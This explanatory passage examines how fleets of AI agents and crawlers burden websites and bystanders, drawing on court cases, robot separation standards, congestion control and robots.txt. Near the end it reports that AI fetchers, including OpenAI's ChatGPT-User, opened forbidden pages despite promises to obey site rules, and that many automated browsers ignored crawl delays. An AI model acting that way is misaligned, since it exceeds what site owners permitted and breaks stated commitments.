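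The policy view also focuses on the people who can change the policy. The developer shapes how a model tends to behave through training, and the operator decides how many copies to run and how often they check. A passenger who asks for tomorrow's first bus usually controls neither, so it would be odd to blame them for the slow server.

Uniform choices cause problems even when they are considerate. If all 1,000 copies stop when the server reports that it is busy, the server soon sits idle, and they all return at once when it stops reporting that it is busy. A policy can avoid this by randomizing. If each copy independently goes ahead with probability one half, about 500 will do so, with a standard deviation of about 16, and the total will almost never reach 600.

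The view is weaker when the copies have different operators. Someone who runs 20 of the 1,000 copies cannot slow the other 980 by changing the instructions they give their own. The developer of the shared model might be able to slow them all, but developers usually do not know which small server the copies are about to visit. Agents built on different models may not make the same choices.

### The crawler that sent one request in a hundred

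American courts faced a similar problem when website owners first sued over automated visitors. The owners relied mainly on trespass to chattels, the civil wrong of interfering with someone else's movable property, in these cases the owners' computers.

The best-known ruling is the Northern District of California's *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000). Bidder's Edge let buyers search many auction sites at once. Its crawler accessed eBay about 100,000 times a day to build the company's database, while eBay's users made about 10 million searches a day. By eBay's figures, the crawler accounted for at most 1.53% of requests and 1.10% of the data eBay transferred. Bidder's Edge put these figures at no more than 1.11% and 0.70%.

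The companies had failed to agree on a licence, mainly because they disagreed about how the searching should work. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a user made a request, which would have reduced the load, but Bidder's Edge wanted to keep crawling the site so that its own database was ready in advance. After the talks broke down, eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge got round them by sending its requests through a rotating set of intermediary computers.

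eBay said the crawler had cost it between $45,323 and $61,804 over ten months. Judge Whyte found the calculation flawed, partly because it assigned Bidder's Edge a proportional share of eBay's total costs instead of measuring what the crawler had added to them. Budolfson makes the same distinction between an average share and an actual effect. Nor was the judge persuaded by eBay's comparison with an army of 100,000 robots entering a competitor's shop every day. For the comparison to be accurate, the robots would have to be fewer than two in every hundred customers, invisible, and no bother to the others.

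eBay won all the same. The judge thought it had a much stronger argument, which was that if Bidder's Edge could go on crawling, other auction search sites would do the same, until eBay's system slowed down, failed or lost data. California law did not require eBay to wait for that to happen. The judge also held that even a small use of eBay's capacity deprived the company of that part of its property. The preliminary injunction barred Bidder's Edge from using automated programs to copy eBay's auction database without written permission, and eBay had to post a $2 million bond in case the order proved wrong.

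The judge also reasoned that even if Bidder's Edge had permission to make individual queries, its crawlers, which made 100,000 a day, exceeded that permission once they began querying repeatedly.

The judge's main argument resembles Parfit's principle about sets of acts, except that most of the acts had not yet happened. Bidder's Edge lost largely because of what other companies might do later. That seems harsh as a verdict on blame, but it is easier to defend as grounds for an injunction, which governs future conduct. A court deciding whether to grant one can consider what will happen if others join in, without having to divide up past damage. To win damages, eBay would have had to show a loss that the crawler itself had caused, and it had not shown one.

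### Harm to the computer or harm to the people

Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California required evidence of injury. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails over 21 months criticising how the company treated its staff. Each went to thousands of employees, perhaps as many as 35,000. Hamidi did not breach any security barrier, and he removed anyone who asked from the list. Intel's computers did not slow down. Even at the highest estimate, he sent about as many messages in 21 months as Bidder's Edge sent requests in a little over two days.

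Intel pointed to the hours its employees had lost reading, discussing and trying to block the messages. The court accepted that they had lost this time but held that the loss was not an injury to the computers, which had worked as Intel intended. It reasoned that an unpleasant letter does not damage the letterbox. Under California law, an electronic message is a trespass only if it damages the receiving system or impairs its functioning.

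The court did not reject the crawler rulings, explaining that the judges had relied partly on the harm crawling could do to a site's equipment, especially if others did the same. It also cited an earlier case, *Thrifty-Tel*, in which an automated dialling program overburdened a telephone company so much that some of its subscribers could not get a line. Those subscribers were bystanders, but the company brought the case because this kind of trespass protects whoever possesses the equipment.

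Many burdens that agents impose would fall outside this rule. The false homicide tip reached the police inbox without otherwise affecting it. The wiki moderator's lost evenings resemble the hours that Intel's staff spent blocking emails. A documentation host with a $5,000 bandwidth bill has a better case, since the court mentioned that Intel had shown no added cost in running its computers. People whose information is stored on someone else's system have a weaker case. The California Court of Appeal (2022) applied *Hamidi* to two people who alleged that insurers and investigators had copied their electronic litigation files from a third party's computers. It held that the loss of privacy and confidentiality they alleged was not the kind of injury this tort requires.

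### Who visits the shop when an agent does?

The leading recent decision on agents and other people's websites, the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), depended on who performs an agent's act. The case concerned Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional agent that can shop for its user. The agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and the appeals court set it aside on 4 August.

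The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The three judges read "whoever" to mean a person or a company, and treated the agent as a tool. Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and on those facts the judges held that the customer accesses Amazon with the agent's help. They were also wary of Amazon's reading because it might have made criminals of ordinary customers who had only asked a browser to shop for them.

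This reasoning has an awkward consequence when harm comes from the number of acts. If each visit counts as the customer's own, a million visits by one company's agents become a million separate acts by a million people, none of whom has done anything objectionable. The company that designed the common policy is then not answerable, at least under this law. The policy view would lead to nearly the opposite result.

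But the harms Amazon claimed were a poorer shopping experience and possible security risks, not overload, and the court found its evidence weak. The court also limited its ruling. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs that includes trespass and negligence, and whether it would rule differently if a company had more control over its agent. Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

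Amazon asked the court to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The dispute then moved to contract law. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That accusation could matter because the judges had tied their decision to the facts before them. Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, a Meta assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that unauthorised agents violated conditions the customers had accepted.

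A contract can settle what a site's owner and its customers owe each other. It does little for a shopper slowed down by other customers' agents, because that shopper has no agreement with those customers or with the companies that made the agents. It may not even bind a company that sends its own agents to the site. In the eBay case, it was unclear whether Bidder's Edge had ever accepted eBay's terms.

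### When does an operator owe a precaution?

Negligence law does not require an agreement, and the person who sues need not own the server. It asks whether someone took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put the test into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss the accident would cause, a person who leaves out the precaution is negligent when

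B < P × L

In an invented case, one operator runs 1,000 agents that look for hospital appointments, and all of them query a regional booking service at the start of every hour. The service can handle 500 simultaneous queries. Above that, there is a 2% chance in any month that it fails for a day, which would cost patients and staff £50,000. The expected loss is 2% of £50,000, or £1,000 a month. Spreading the queries over the hour, at about 17 a minute, would remove almost all the risk and cost the operator £500 a month in engineering time and slightly later results. This is less than the expected loss, so the operator owes the precaution.

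The formula has to be applied here to the fleet as a whole, because a single agent's query hardly changes the risk. An operator who applied the test to one agent at a time would never find that they owed anything.

Suppose the same agents are divided among five operators with 200 each, and each operator could spread out its queries for £100 a month. If only one does so, 800 queries still arrive together and overload the service. If two do, the remaining 600 still overload it. If three do, only 400 arrive together and the danger is removed. Three operators could therefore save £1,000 a month for £300. But while none of the others acts, each can show that its own precaution would have made no difference, so all five are excused under the formula.

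This failure occurs when one operator's effect on the risk is smaller than its share, because the load is so far above the limit that a single withdrawal doesn't bring it back below. This is the reverse of Budolfson's point about buffers. Dividing the loss does not by itself cause the failure. If each of the five operators reduced the risk by a fifth by spreading its queries, each would prevent £200 of expected loss for £100, and the formula would give the right answer for each. The formula can also fail when an operator doesn't know what the others have done. The third operator's precaution is worth £1,000 if exactly two others have acted and nothing otherwise, and it may have no way of knowing whether they have.

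A court could instead make each operator liable for its share of the traffic. Each of the five would then bear a fifth of the expected loss, £200 a month, and would have a reason to spend £100. The Supreme Court of California took a similar approach in 1980 for people who had been harmed before birth by the drug DES. They could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. Applying this to web traffic would be new. Courts are also generally reluctant to award damages for lost time or money when nobody has been injured and no property has been damaged, so a patient who spends an hour reloading a booking page would probably get nothing.

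The calculation also requires numbers that outsiders rarely have. Nobody knows how often such overloads happen, so P is mostly guesswork. Incident-reporting laws may produce some of the evidence, but a court would still need to know whose agents sent which requests. Identifying agents was part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity's browser could have sent a line of text telling Amazon that an agent was active, but Perplexity chose not to send it. A site can't work out any operator's share if it can't distinguish agents from people.

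## How does a collaborative robot keep a safe distance from people?

Engineers can often measure the figures they need to judge the risk from a robot, whereas courts would struggle to find such figures for the risk to a web service. Engineers can measure how long a robot's arm takes to stop and how far it travels in that time. From this they calculate the smallest safe gap between a moving robot and a person, and they make the robot slow down or stop before the gap gets any smaller. This method, called speed and separation monitoring, protects anyone who comes near, including people uninvolved in the robot's task.

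Factories traditionally kept people out of a robot's area while it was running. A collaborative robot shares its workspace with people, for example by holding a part while a worker screws it down. ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016), a technical specification, sets requirements for such workplaces, including how to calculate the safe distance. Robot standards call the worker at the machine the "operator" and the company responsible for running it the "user", which can confuse readers who know AI agents. The robot must also keep a safe distance from people who are neither, such as a colleague walking past.

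### From detection to restart

The robot's control system must first detect where people are. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a prototype that used laser scanners to measure the position and velocity of people and anything else that moved. The software combined these measurements with the robot's reported position and velocity to calculate the required distance between the robot and the person or object. It stopped the robot if the gap was too small and restarted it once the gap was large enough.

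The protective separation distance is the smallest permitted gap between the robot and a person. It must leave the robot enough room to stop before it hits the person, and it changes constantly because both of them move. Strictly, engineers should calculate it for each pair of moving robot part and human body part. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* simplifies this by treating the whole person as one rigid object.

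Many factories use a simpler arrangement that divides the floor into three areas by distance from the robot and does not measure how fast people move, as *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) explains. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied two working robot cells of this kind in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops if anyone enters the protective field and runs at full speed if both fields are clear. When someone is only in the warning field, the robot's speed rises in proportion to their distance from the edge of the protective field. If the protective field ended at 1.2 metres and the warning field at 2.2, the robot would run at half speed while someone stood 1.7 metres away.

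Slowing down early also shortens the eventual stop. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* points out that slowing down suits places where people may only be passing, since the robot can keep working at a lower speed.

Restarting the robot needs as much care as stopping it. If the scanner no longer detects anyone, the person may have left, or they may have crouched behind a workbench that blocks its view. The robot can safely restart by itself only if its sensors cover every such place. Otherwise someone has to check that the area is clear and press a reset button.

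### What the distance has to cover

ISO/TS 15066 adds up six distances:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and comes to a stop.
- Sr is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand or another part of the body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
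- Zd is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the possible error in the robot's position.

If the system does not measure the person's speed, engineers assume that they are walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose that the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. The person has 0.4 seconds in which to walk, so Sh is 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it brakes. While braking, its average speed is half its starting speed, so it covers another 0.15 metres. If C and the two measurement errors come to 0.26 metres together, the total is

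0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.26 = 1.15 metres

With the same braking force, a robot moving half as fast needs half the time to stop. The table gives the distance for three speeds, with all lengths in metres.

| Robot speed | Stopping time | Sh | Sr | Ss | C + Zd + Zr | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 s | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 1.15 |
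| 2.0 m/s | 0.60 s | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 2.18 |

At 1.0 metre per second, the person's own movement accounts for more than half of the safe distance. Halving the robot's speed shortens the distance by 0.40 metres, 0.24 metres of which is because the person has less time to walk into danger. The robot's braking distance matters more at high speeds, because it grows with the square of the speed.

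The calculation also sets a minimum distance, however slowly the robot moves. A person could walk 0.16 metres during this robot's reaction time, and the allowances would add another 0.26 metres. The robot would therefore have to stop whenever someone came within 0.42 metres, so it could not hand them a tool.

Manufacturers' data can make the required distance look too short. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example for the UR10e, a common collaborative arm, with a speed of 5 metres per second, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres. These values give a required distance of 23.6 centimetres, before adding the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. But an arm that brakes at a constant rate from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres. To stop within 5 centimetres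 in that time, it could be moving at only about 1 metre per second. Each value may be possible separately, but an engineer has to check that the arm can achieve them all at once.

### Workers and people who walk past

A large protective field lets a robot move fast, but people walk into it more often, and each time the robot has to stop and restart. A small field causes fewer stops, but the robot has to brake harder or move more slowly. Which size is more productive depends on how many people pass, which nobody knows when the factory installs the robot.

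Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people went over several shifts, and software to separate those working at the cell from those walking by. Their method replays the recorded paths against each permitted field and counts the stops each group would have triggered. It then adds the time lost to stops and to slower movement. The recommended field is the one with the smallest total loss.

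If a large field causes 60 stops per shift, a small one causes 15, and each stop lasts 20 seconds, the robot loses 20 minutes per shift with the large field and 5 with the small one. If the robot also loses 8 minutes with the small field because it has to move more slowly, the total is 13 minutes, so the small field is still better. In a quiet corner with a quarter of the traffic, the robot would lose only 5 minutes with the large field and more than 9 with the small one.

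In one of the real cells, the method shortened the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The evidence is modest because there were only two cells and confidentiality agreements kept Bajrami and colleagues from publishing all the data. They could not recruit more companies for the trial, partly because a changed safety concept needs a new risk assessment. They compare the productivity gain with reductions in task time of up to 26.5% for robots that recalculate their zones continuously, but those robots had near-perfect information about where people were.

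The company cannot trade the safe distance for output, even though the method counts a passer-by only as lost production time, because the software chooses only among fields that satisfy the distance formula. If the software instead subtracted a penalty for each person who came too close, a large enough gain in output could outweigh the penalty. Companies feel pressure to reduce the distance. In a survey of German firms that install robots, which Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

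### Robots that may touch people

A robot that hands tools to people needs a different rule. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) contrasts two approaches in ISO/TS 15066. Speed and separation monitoring forbids contact between a person and a moving robot. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits its force and pressure, so the permitted speed depends on the robot's mass and shape and on how much the affected part of the body can tolerate.

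The rules distinguish between two kinds of contact, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part, such as a hand. In transient contact, it pushes the person, who can move back. Force limits matter most when a broad or padded surface touches someone, and pressure limits when the surface is sharp. A push of 100 newtons over ten square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same push over a tenth of a square centimetre, such as the corner of a metal part, produces a hundred times as much. An arm that pushes lightly can therefore become dangerous when it picks up a sharp workpiece.

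A simple spring model shows why heavy robots have to move slowly. When the arm hits a part of the body with stiffness k at a relative speed v, the force peaks at about v × √(μk), where μ is an effective mass that depends on both the arm and the body part. To keep the force below a limit F, the speed must stay below

v = F / √(μk)

If F is 100 newtons, k is 50,000 newtons per metre and μ is 2 kilograms, the limit is about 0.32 metres per second. A much lighter arm that reduces μ to half a kilogram doubles the limit to 0.63. These numbers are invented. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, ISO/TS 15066 contains real limits for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds. They expect distance monitoring or ordinary spatial separation to remain the better choice for many fast applications.

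Power and force limiting imposes more on bystanders than on workers, who may accept an occasional bump as part of the job. A visitor has not agreed to any contact, however gentle. Height also matters, because an arm that brushes an adult's shoulder could hit a child in the face.

### How engineers test the gap

A test has to show that the robot stops far enough from a person. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a protocol from a European project on robot safety, measures the distance between the robot and a test object after the robot has fully stopped. If the risk assessment does not specify a minimum distance, the protocol calculates it as C + Zd + Sh, where C is the intrusion distance, Zd is the error in the person's position and Sh is the distance the person moves.

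The earlier example shows why the test adds Sh. If a stationary dummy is 1.15 metres away when the robot detects it, the robot moves 0.25 metres and stops 0.90 metres from the dummy. A person walking towards the robot would have covered 0.64 metres of that gap in the meantime, and the remaining 0.26 metres is needed for reach and measurement errors. A tester who accepted any gap above zero would approve a robot that could hit someone who was walking.

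The robot's own record is weak evidence that it kept a safe distance, because a sensor that detects people late also records them late. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* therefore uses a separate high-speed camera. The protocol applies only to factories and warehouses, and it requires a risk assessment before testing begins.

*Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces* (Marvel, 2013) proposes a NIST metric that considers both safety and the effect on productivity, because a robot that never moved would pass any test based on distance alone. The metric places one bounding region around the robot and another around the obstacle, and accounts for sensor uncertainty. If the regions collide, the severity of the failure is measured by the percentage of volume penetrated. Engineers can then distinguish a system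 that lets in a fingertip from one that lets in a whole arm, even though each has failed once.

Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, examined the inputs to the distance formula and published analyses and test results. Laboratories can compare their results only if they also measure in the same way. The US Robotic Industries Association drew up the scope of a technical report, TR R15.1006, on how and under what conditions to measure the speeds and positions of robots, workpieces and obstacles. A European catalogue of standards lists the report as under development, and it is meant as non-binding guidance.

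### What changed in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and use in a workplace. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025, replacing the 2011 editions.

Part 2 absorbed the content of ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that the distance formula is now in Annex L, which is binding. The limits for body contact are in Annex M, which is informative, but the main text refers to them and requires engineers to measure forces and pressures. The main text also calls for a specific risk assessment of contact with the head or face.

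The new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application." This matters because a robot's safety depends on what it is doing and where. An arm that safely moves foam blocks could injure someone when it moves knives, even if its certificate is the same.

The requirements also became more explicit. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, counts more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, up from just a few in 2011. Nelson Shea chairs the ISO working group on industrial robots and works for the manufacturer Universal Robots. New provisions cover restarting after a stop, limits on stopping time and distance, and protection against cyberattacks. An intruder who altered the configured stopping time would make the distance calculation wrong without touching the robot.

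Small, weak robots now face lighter requirements. Hartmann and colleagues give the limits for this class as a moving mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres per second. Most industrial robots exceed at least one of these limits. Those that do usually have to meet performance level d, a reliability level that allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

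Experts disagree about whether the annex in Part 2 that assigns performance levels to safety functions is binding. Hartmann and colleagues say it is. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the ISO robotics committee, calls it informative in his article for IBF Solutions and explains that designers may deviate from the default after a more thorough risk assessment.

On 7 September 2026, the European Union listed the new editions as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive. A manufacturer that follows them can now presume that its robot meets the EU safety requirements they cover. Nelson Shea expected ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027.

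### When the assumptions fail

The assumed walking speed comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety equipment. The 2010 edition bases its values on practical experience and does not cover people who run, jump or fall (ISO, 2010). Someone running at 4 metres per second would need 2.11 metres of separation from the robot in the worked example. If the robot begins to react only at 1.15 metres, the runner reaches it before it has stopped. A factory can forbid running, but a shopping centre can't rely on children to obey such a rule.

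The sensors and the control system must also work every time. A limit of one dangerous failure per million hours is strict for a single machine, which would need more than a century of continuous operation to run that long. But 10,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulate 40 million hours, so the limit would still allow up to 40 such failures a year. Most would probably hurt nobody, since someone would have to be within reach when the safety function was needed and failed, but operators of a large fleet would still need to plan for them.

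Timing is an additional difficulty for robots that use learned models. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the distance calculation must include the software's longest possible response time and the effects of hardware faults. An average response time is not enough, because a person may step forward when the software is at its slowest. Suppose a robot relied on a large vision-language model, which interprets images and text, and the model took up to two seconds to detect a person. With the other values unchanged, the required distance would rise from 1.15 to 6.09 metres. Such a model could still choose which part to pick up next, as long as a faster, separately tested system determined when the robot should stop.

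Bajrami and colleagues used their camera in a similar way. The camera recommends a field but cannot change it, and a safety engineer reviews each recommendation before the factory adopts it. If the camera misclassifies a passer-by as a worker, the recommendation gets worse, but the laser scanner still stops the robot. The companies allowed the trial in their working cells only on this condition.

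ISO/TS 15066 also requires a risk assessment of both the robot and the workplace. Engineers have to consider where people enter, what the robot carries and what could block a sensor's view. If someone later moves a shelf in front of the scanner, the formula for the safe distance stays the same, but the scanner may no longer detect a person who comes too close. An agent that may send a robot into any room of a building therefore undermines the method unless somebody has assessed every room.

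The formula also does not protect people from a robot that stands still in the wrong place, as the delivery robot in Pittsburgh did. A robot that stops in a narrow doorway can meet every separation requirement and still trap the people behind it. Preventing this takes another rule, such as one that makes the robot keep an escape route clear or move aside slowly when someone needs to pass.

### Robots among the public

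ISO 10218 does not cover most places where the public meets robots. ISO (2025) excludes from Part 1 any situation where the public, people of all ages or adults who are not at work have access. ISO/TS 15066 also applied only to industrial robots, although it suggested its principles could be useful elsewhere. The distance formula does not depend on whether a person is an employee, but outside a workplace the company has less control over how people behave and cannot train them all.

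The relevant standard for service robots is ISO 13482, which covers personal and commercial uses but excludes industrial and medical ones. As of June 2026, ISO had sent a revised edition for final approval but had not yet published it. The revised edition bases its safety requirements partly on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. A draft (ISO, 2024) set no requirements for service robots that take part in road traffic, which leaves a gap for delivery robots that cross streets.

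In a separate working draft on rules common to industrial and service robots, ISO notes that service robots may be used with people of any age or ability, which makes fixed assumptions about those people harder to defend. A system that looks for the outline of a standing adult may miss a toddler or someone lying on the floor, and a beep before the robot moves won't warn a deaf person.

Two-legged humanoid robots create a further problem because stopping can be dangerous. An ordinary arm can cut its power and hold its position with brakes, but a balancing robot may fall over without power. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples, it can hit someone 1.7 metres away, beyond the 1.15 metres in the worked example. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook both balance and contact with untrained people.

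ISO 25785-1 is intended to cover robots that balance actively. The committee draft that ISO was circulating in June 2026 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't settle how these robots should behave among the public. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028.

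Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft from China's industry ministry calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on safety and on assessing the robots' effects on society. The country has developed more than 400 humanoid models, and a government programme aims to have the capacity, by the end of 2026, to deploy them by the ten thousand. The draft also proposes unique identifiers for humanoid robots. If the public could look these up, a person knocked over by a robot could find out which company was running it.

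## Can a safe-distance rule work for websites, queues and networks?

A website's closest equivalent to the gap around a robot is its spare capacity, the difference between the load it can handle and the load it is carrying. An agent that slowed down before it ran out would protect the site's other visitors, much as a robot protects a worker by slowing down in time. The internet has had a rule for slowing down since the late 1980s, but in its original form computers apply it only once the network is overloaded.

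### How senders share a crowded line

In October 1986, the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A 2,000-character page that used to take half a second to send now took almost seven minutes. Jacobson, in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), found that the networking software in Berkeley's version of Unix partly caused the slowdown.

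Computers send data in small packets, and a router that receives more packets than it can forward discards some of them. If the senders all retransmit the lost packets at full speed, the copies keep the line full and hardly any new data gets through. Engineers fixed this by programming computers to treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion and send less. This protects everyone else on the line without the sender needing to know who they are or how much the line can carry.

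The usual method of congestion control is additive increase and multiplicative decrease. A sender raises its rate by a fixed amount each round as long as its packets arrive, and cuts it by a fixed proportion, often half, when it loses some. Suppose two senders share a line that carries 100 packets per round. Each adds 10 packets after a round without losses and halves its rate after a round in which the total exceeds 100.

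| Round | Sender A | Sender B | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 120 (losses) | 60 |
| 4 | 45 | 15 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 55 | 25 | 80 | 30 |
| 6 | 65 | 35 | 100 | 30 |
| 7 | 75 | 45 | 120 (losses) | 30 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 60 | 15 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the difference unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. The difference falls from 60 to 7.5 by round 12, although neither sender has information that the other exists. Other combinations would not have this effect. If both senders added and subtracted 10, the difference would stay at 60. If both doubled and halved, A would always send seven times as much as B.

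The example assumes that both senders lose packets in the same round. If only B had lost packets in round 3, B would have dropped to 15 while A rose to 100, and the difference would have grown to 85. Gorinsky and Vin (2002) criticise the theoretical case for the method because it also assumes that everyone receives the same feedback. They report, from both theory and experiments, that real internet traffic does not converge to the fairest division.

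Even an equal division of the line may be unfair to bystanders, because it is equal between connections, not between people. If 99 agents in one fleet share the line with one person, and each has one connection, the person gets one packet in a hundred.

Engineers later found a way to react to congestion sooner. Delay rises as packets queue at a router, before the router starts discarding them, so it gives an early warning. According to *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, this idea was controversial when Brakmo and Peterson used it in TCP Vegas in 1994, but it has since influenced many other designs, including Google's BBR.

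### What a website can ask of its visitors

Congestion control limits how fast data crosses a network. It does little to protect a database that needs ten seconds to answer a tiny query, so websites need their own signals.

The oldest such rule is robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers may or may not visit. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site. *RFC 9309*, the current standard, defines rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and states that these are "not a form of access authorization." It contains only "allow" and "disallow" rules, so a site can ask crawlers to stay off its search page but can't ask them to wait 30 seconds between visits. Many sites add a nonstandard "crawl-delay" line for that purpose.

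A crawler that cannot get a site's robots.txt file must assume that the whole site is off limits if the server reports an internal failure, but it may visit everything if the server refuses to hand over the file. Site owners could easily expect the opposite, and so can researchers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), a survey of the 10,000 most popular websites, originally counted 715 sites that had refused to hand over the file as banning every crawler. Correcting this error lowered the share of sites that banned OpenAI's training crawler from 25.2% to 16.8%.

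A server can also respond to an individual request with the code 429, which means "too many requests" and signals that the client should slow down. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) explains that the response can include a line called Retry-After, which gives the waiting time. The code 503, which means that the service is temporarily unavailable, can carry the same line. If the server gives no waiting time, *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, requires the client to use a cautious method such as exponential backoff with jitter. The client waits longer after each failure and adds a random amount, so that clients turned away together do not all return at once.

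Under the specification, clients also reuse an identifying key when they repeat a request that changes something. Without a key, a booking agent that never received the reply to its first request might repeat it and hold a second set of appointment slots.

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, give a typical formula for the wait before retry k, counting from zero:

wait = base × 2^k + a random amount between 0 and base

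The wait also has an upper limit. With a base of one second, the first retry comes after one to two seconds and the fourth after eight to nine. That works for a few dozen agents. But if a server that can answer 100 requests per second turns away 1,000 agents at once, they will all make their first retry within the same second, and the server would need at least ten seconds to answer them. Retry-After can cause the same bunching if the server sends every agent the same ten-second wait and none of them adds a random delay.

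HiveMind avoids this within a single fleet by passing all requests through one program. The program raises the number of simultaneous requests by half a request at a time while responses are fast and halves it when they are slow or fail. If at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, it stops sending for ten seconds and then tries a single request. Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind after they ran 11 coding agents at once and three crashed. They concluded that all 11 agents would have finished if their starts had been five seconds apart.

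In tests on a simulated service with 10 to 50 agents, 72% to 100% of uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 0% to 18% under HiveMind, a program that makes agents wait their turn. Limiting simultaneous requests was not enough by itself, since 82% of agents still failed without automatic retries. The waiting made the whole job take longer. An operator has a selfish reason to accept this delay when its own agents would otherwise fail, but less reason when only strangers would notice the overload.

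### Do crawlers and agents obey?

For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), researchers changed the robots.txt file on one of their institution's busy websites every two weeks. When the file asked for 30 seconds between visits, bots that identified themselves complied 62% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 31% when the file restricted most bots to one part of the site and to 26% when it banned most of them altogether. Automated browsers, many of which are probably scrapers that hide their identity, respected the delay only 4% of the time.

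The 62% figure probably overstates compliance. Many bots already left 30 seconds between visits before the file specified that delay, and a bot that came only once counted as compliant. Nine of the 34 bots in the delay test never opened the file. Still, Amazon's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's crawlers noticeably changed their behaviour in response to the rules.

Those visits date from early 2025, and much of the traffic now comes from assistants that fetch a page because a user asked a question. AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these fetches. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT-User opened forbidden pages on a test server while OpenAI was promising in its documentation that the bot would obey the file. OpenAI removed the promise in December 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), and now states that the rules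 may not apply because a person started the request. Perplexity and Google take a similar position, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file.

OpenAI's argument is partly convincing, since nobody expects a person to read robots.txt before opening a page in a browser. But the company, rather than the user, decides how many pages the assistant fetches and how quickly.

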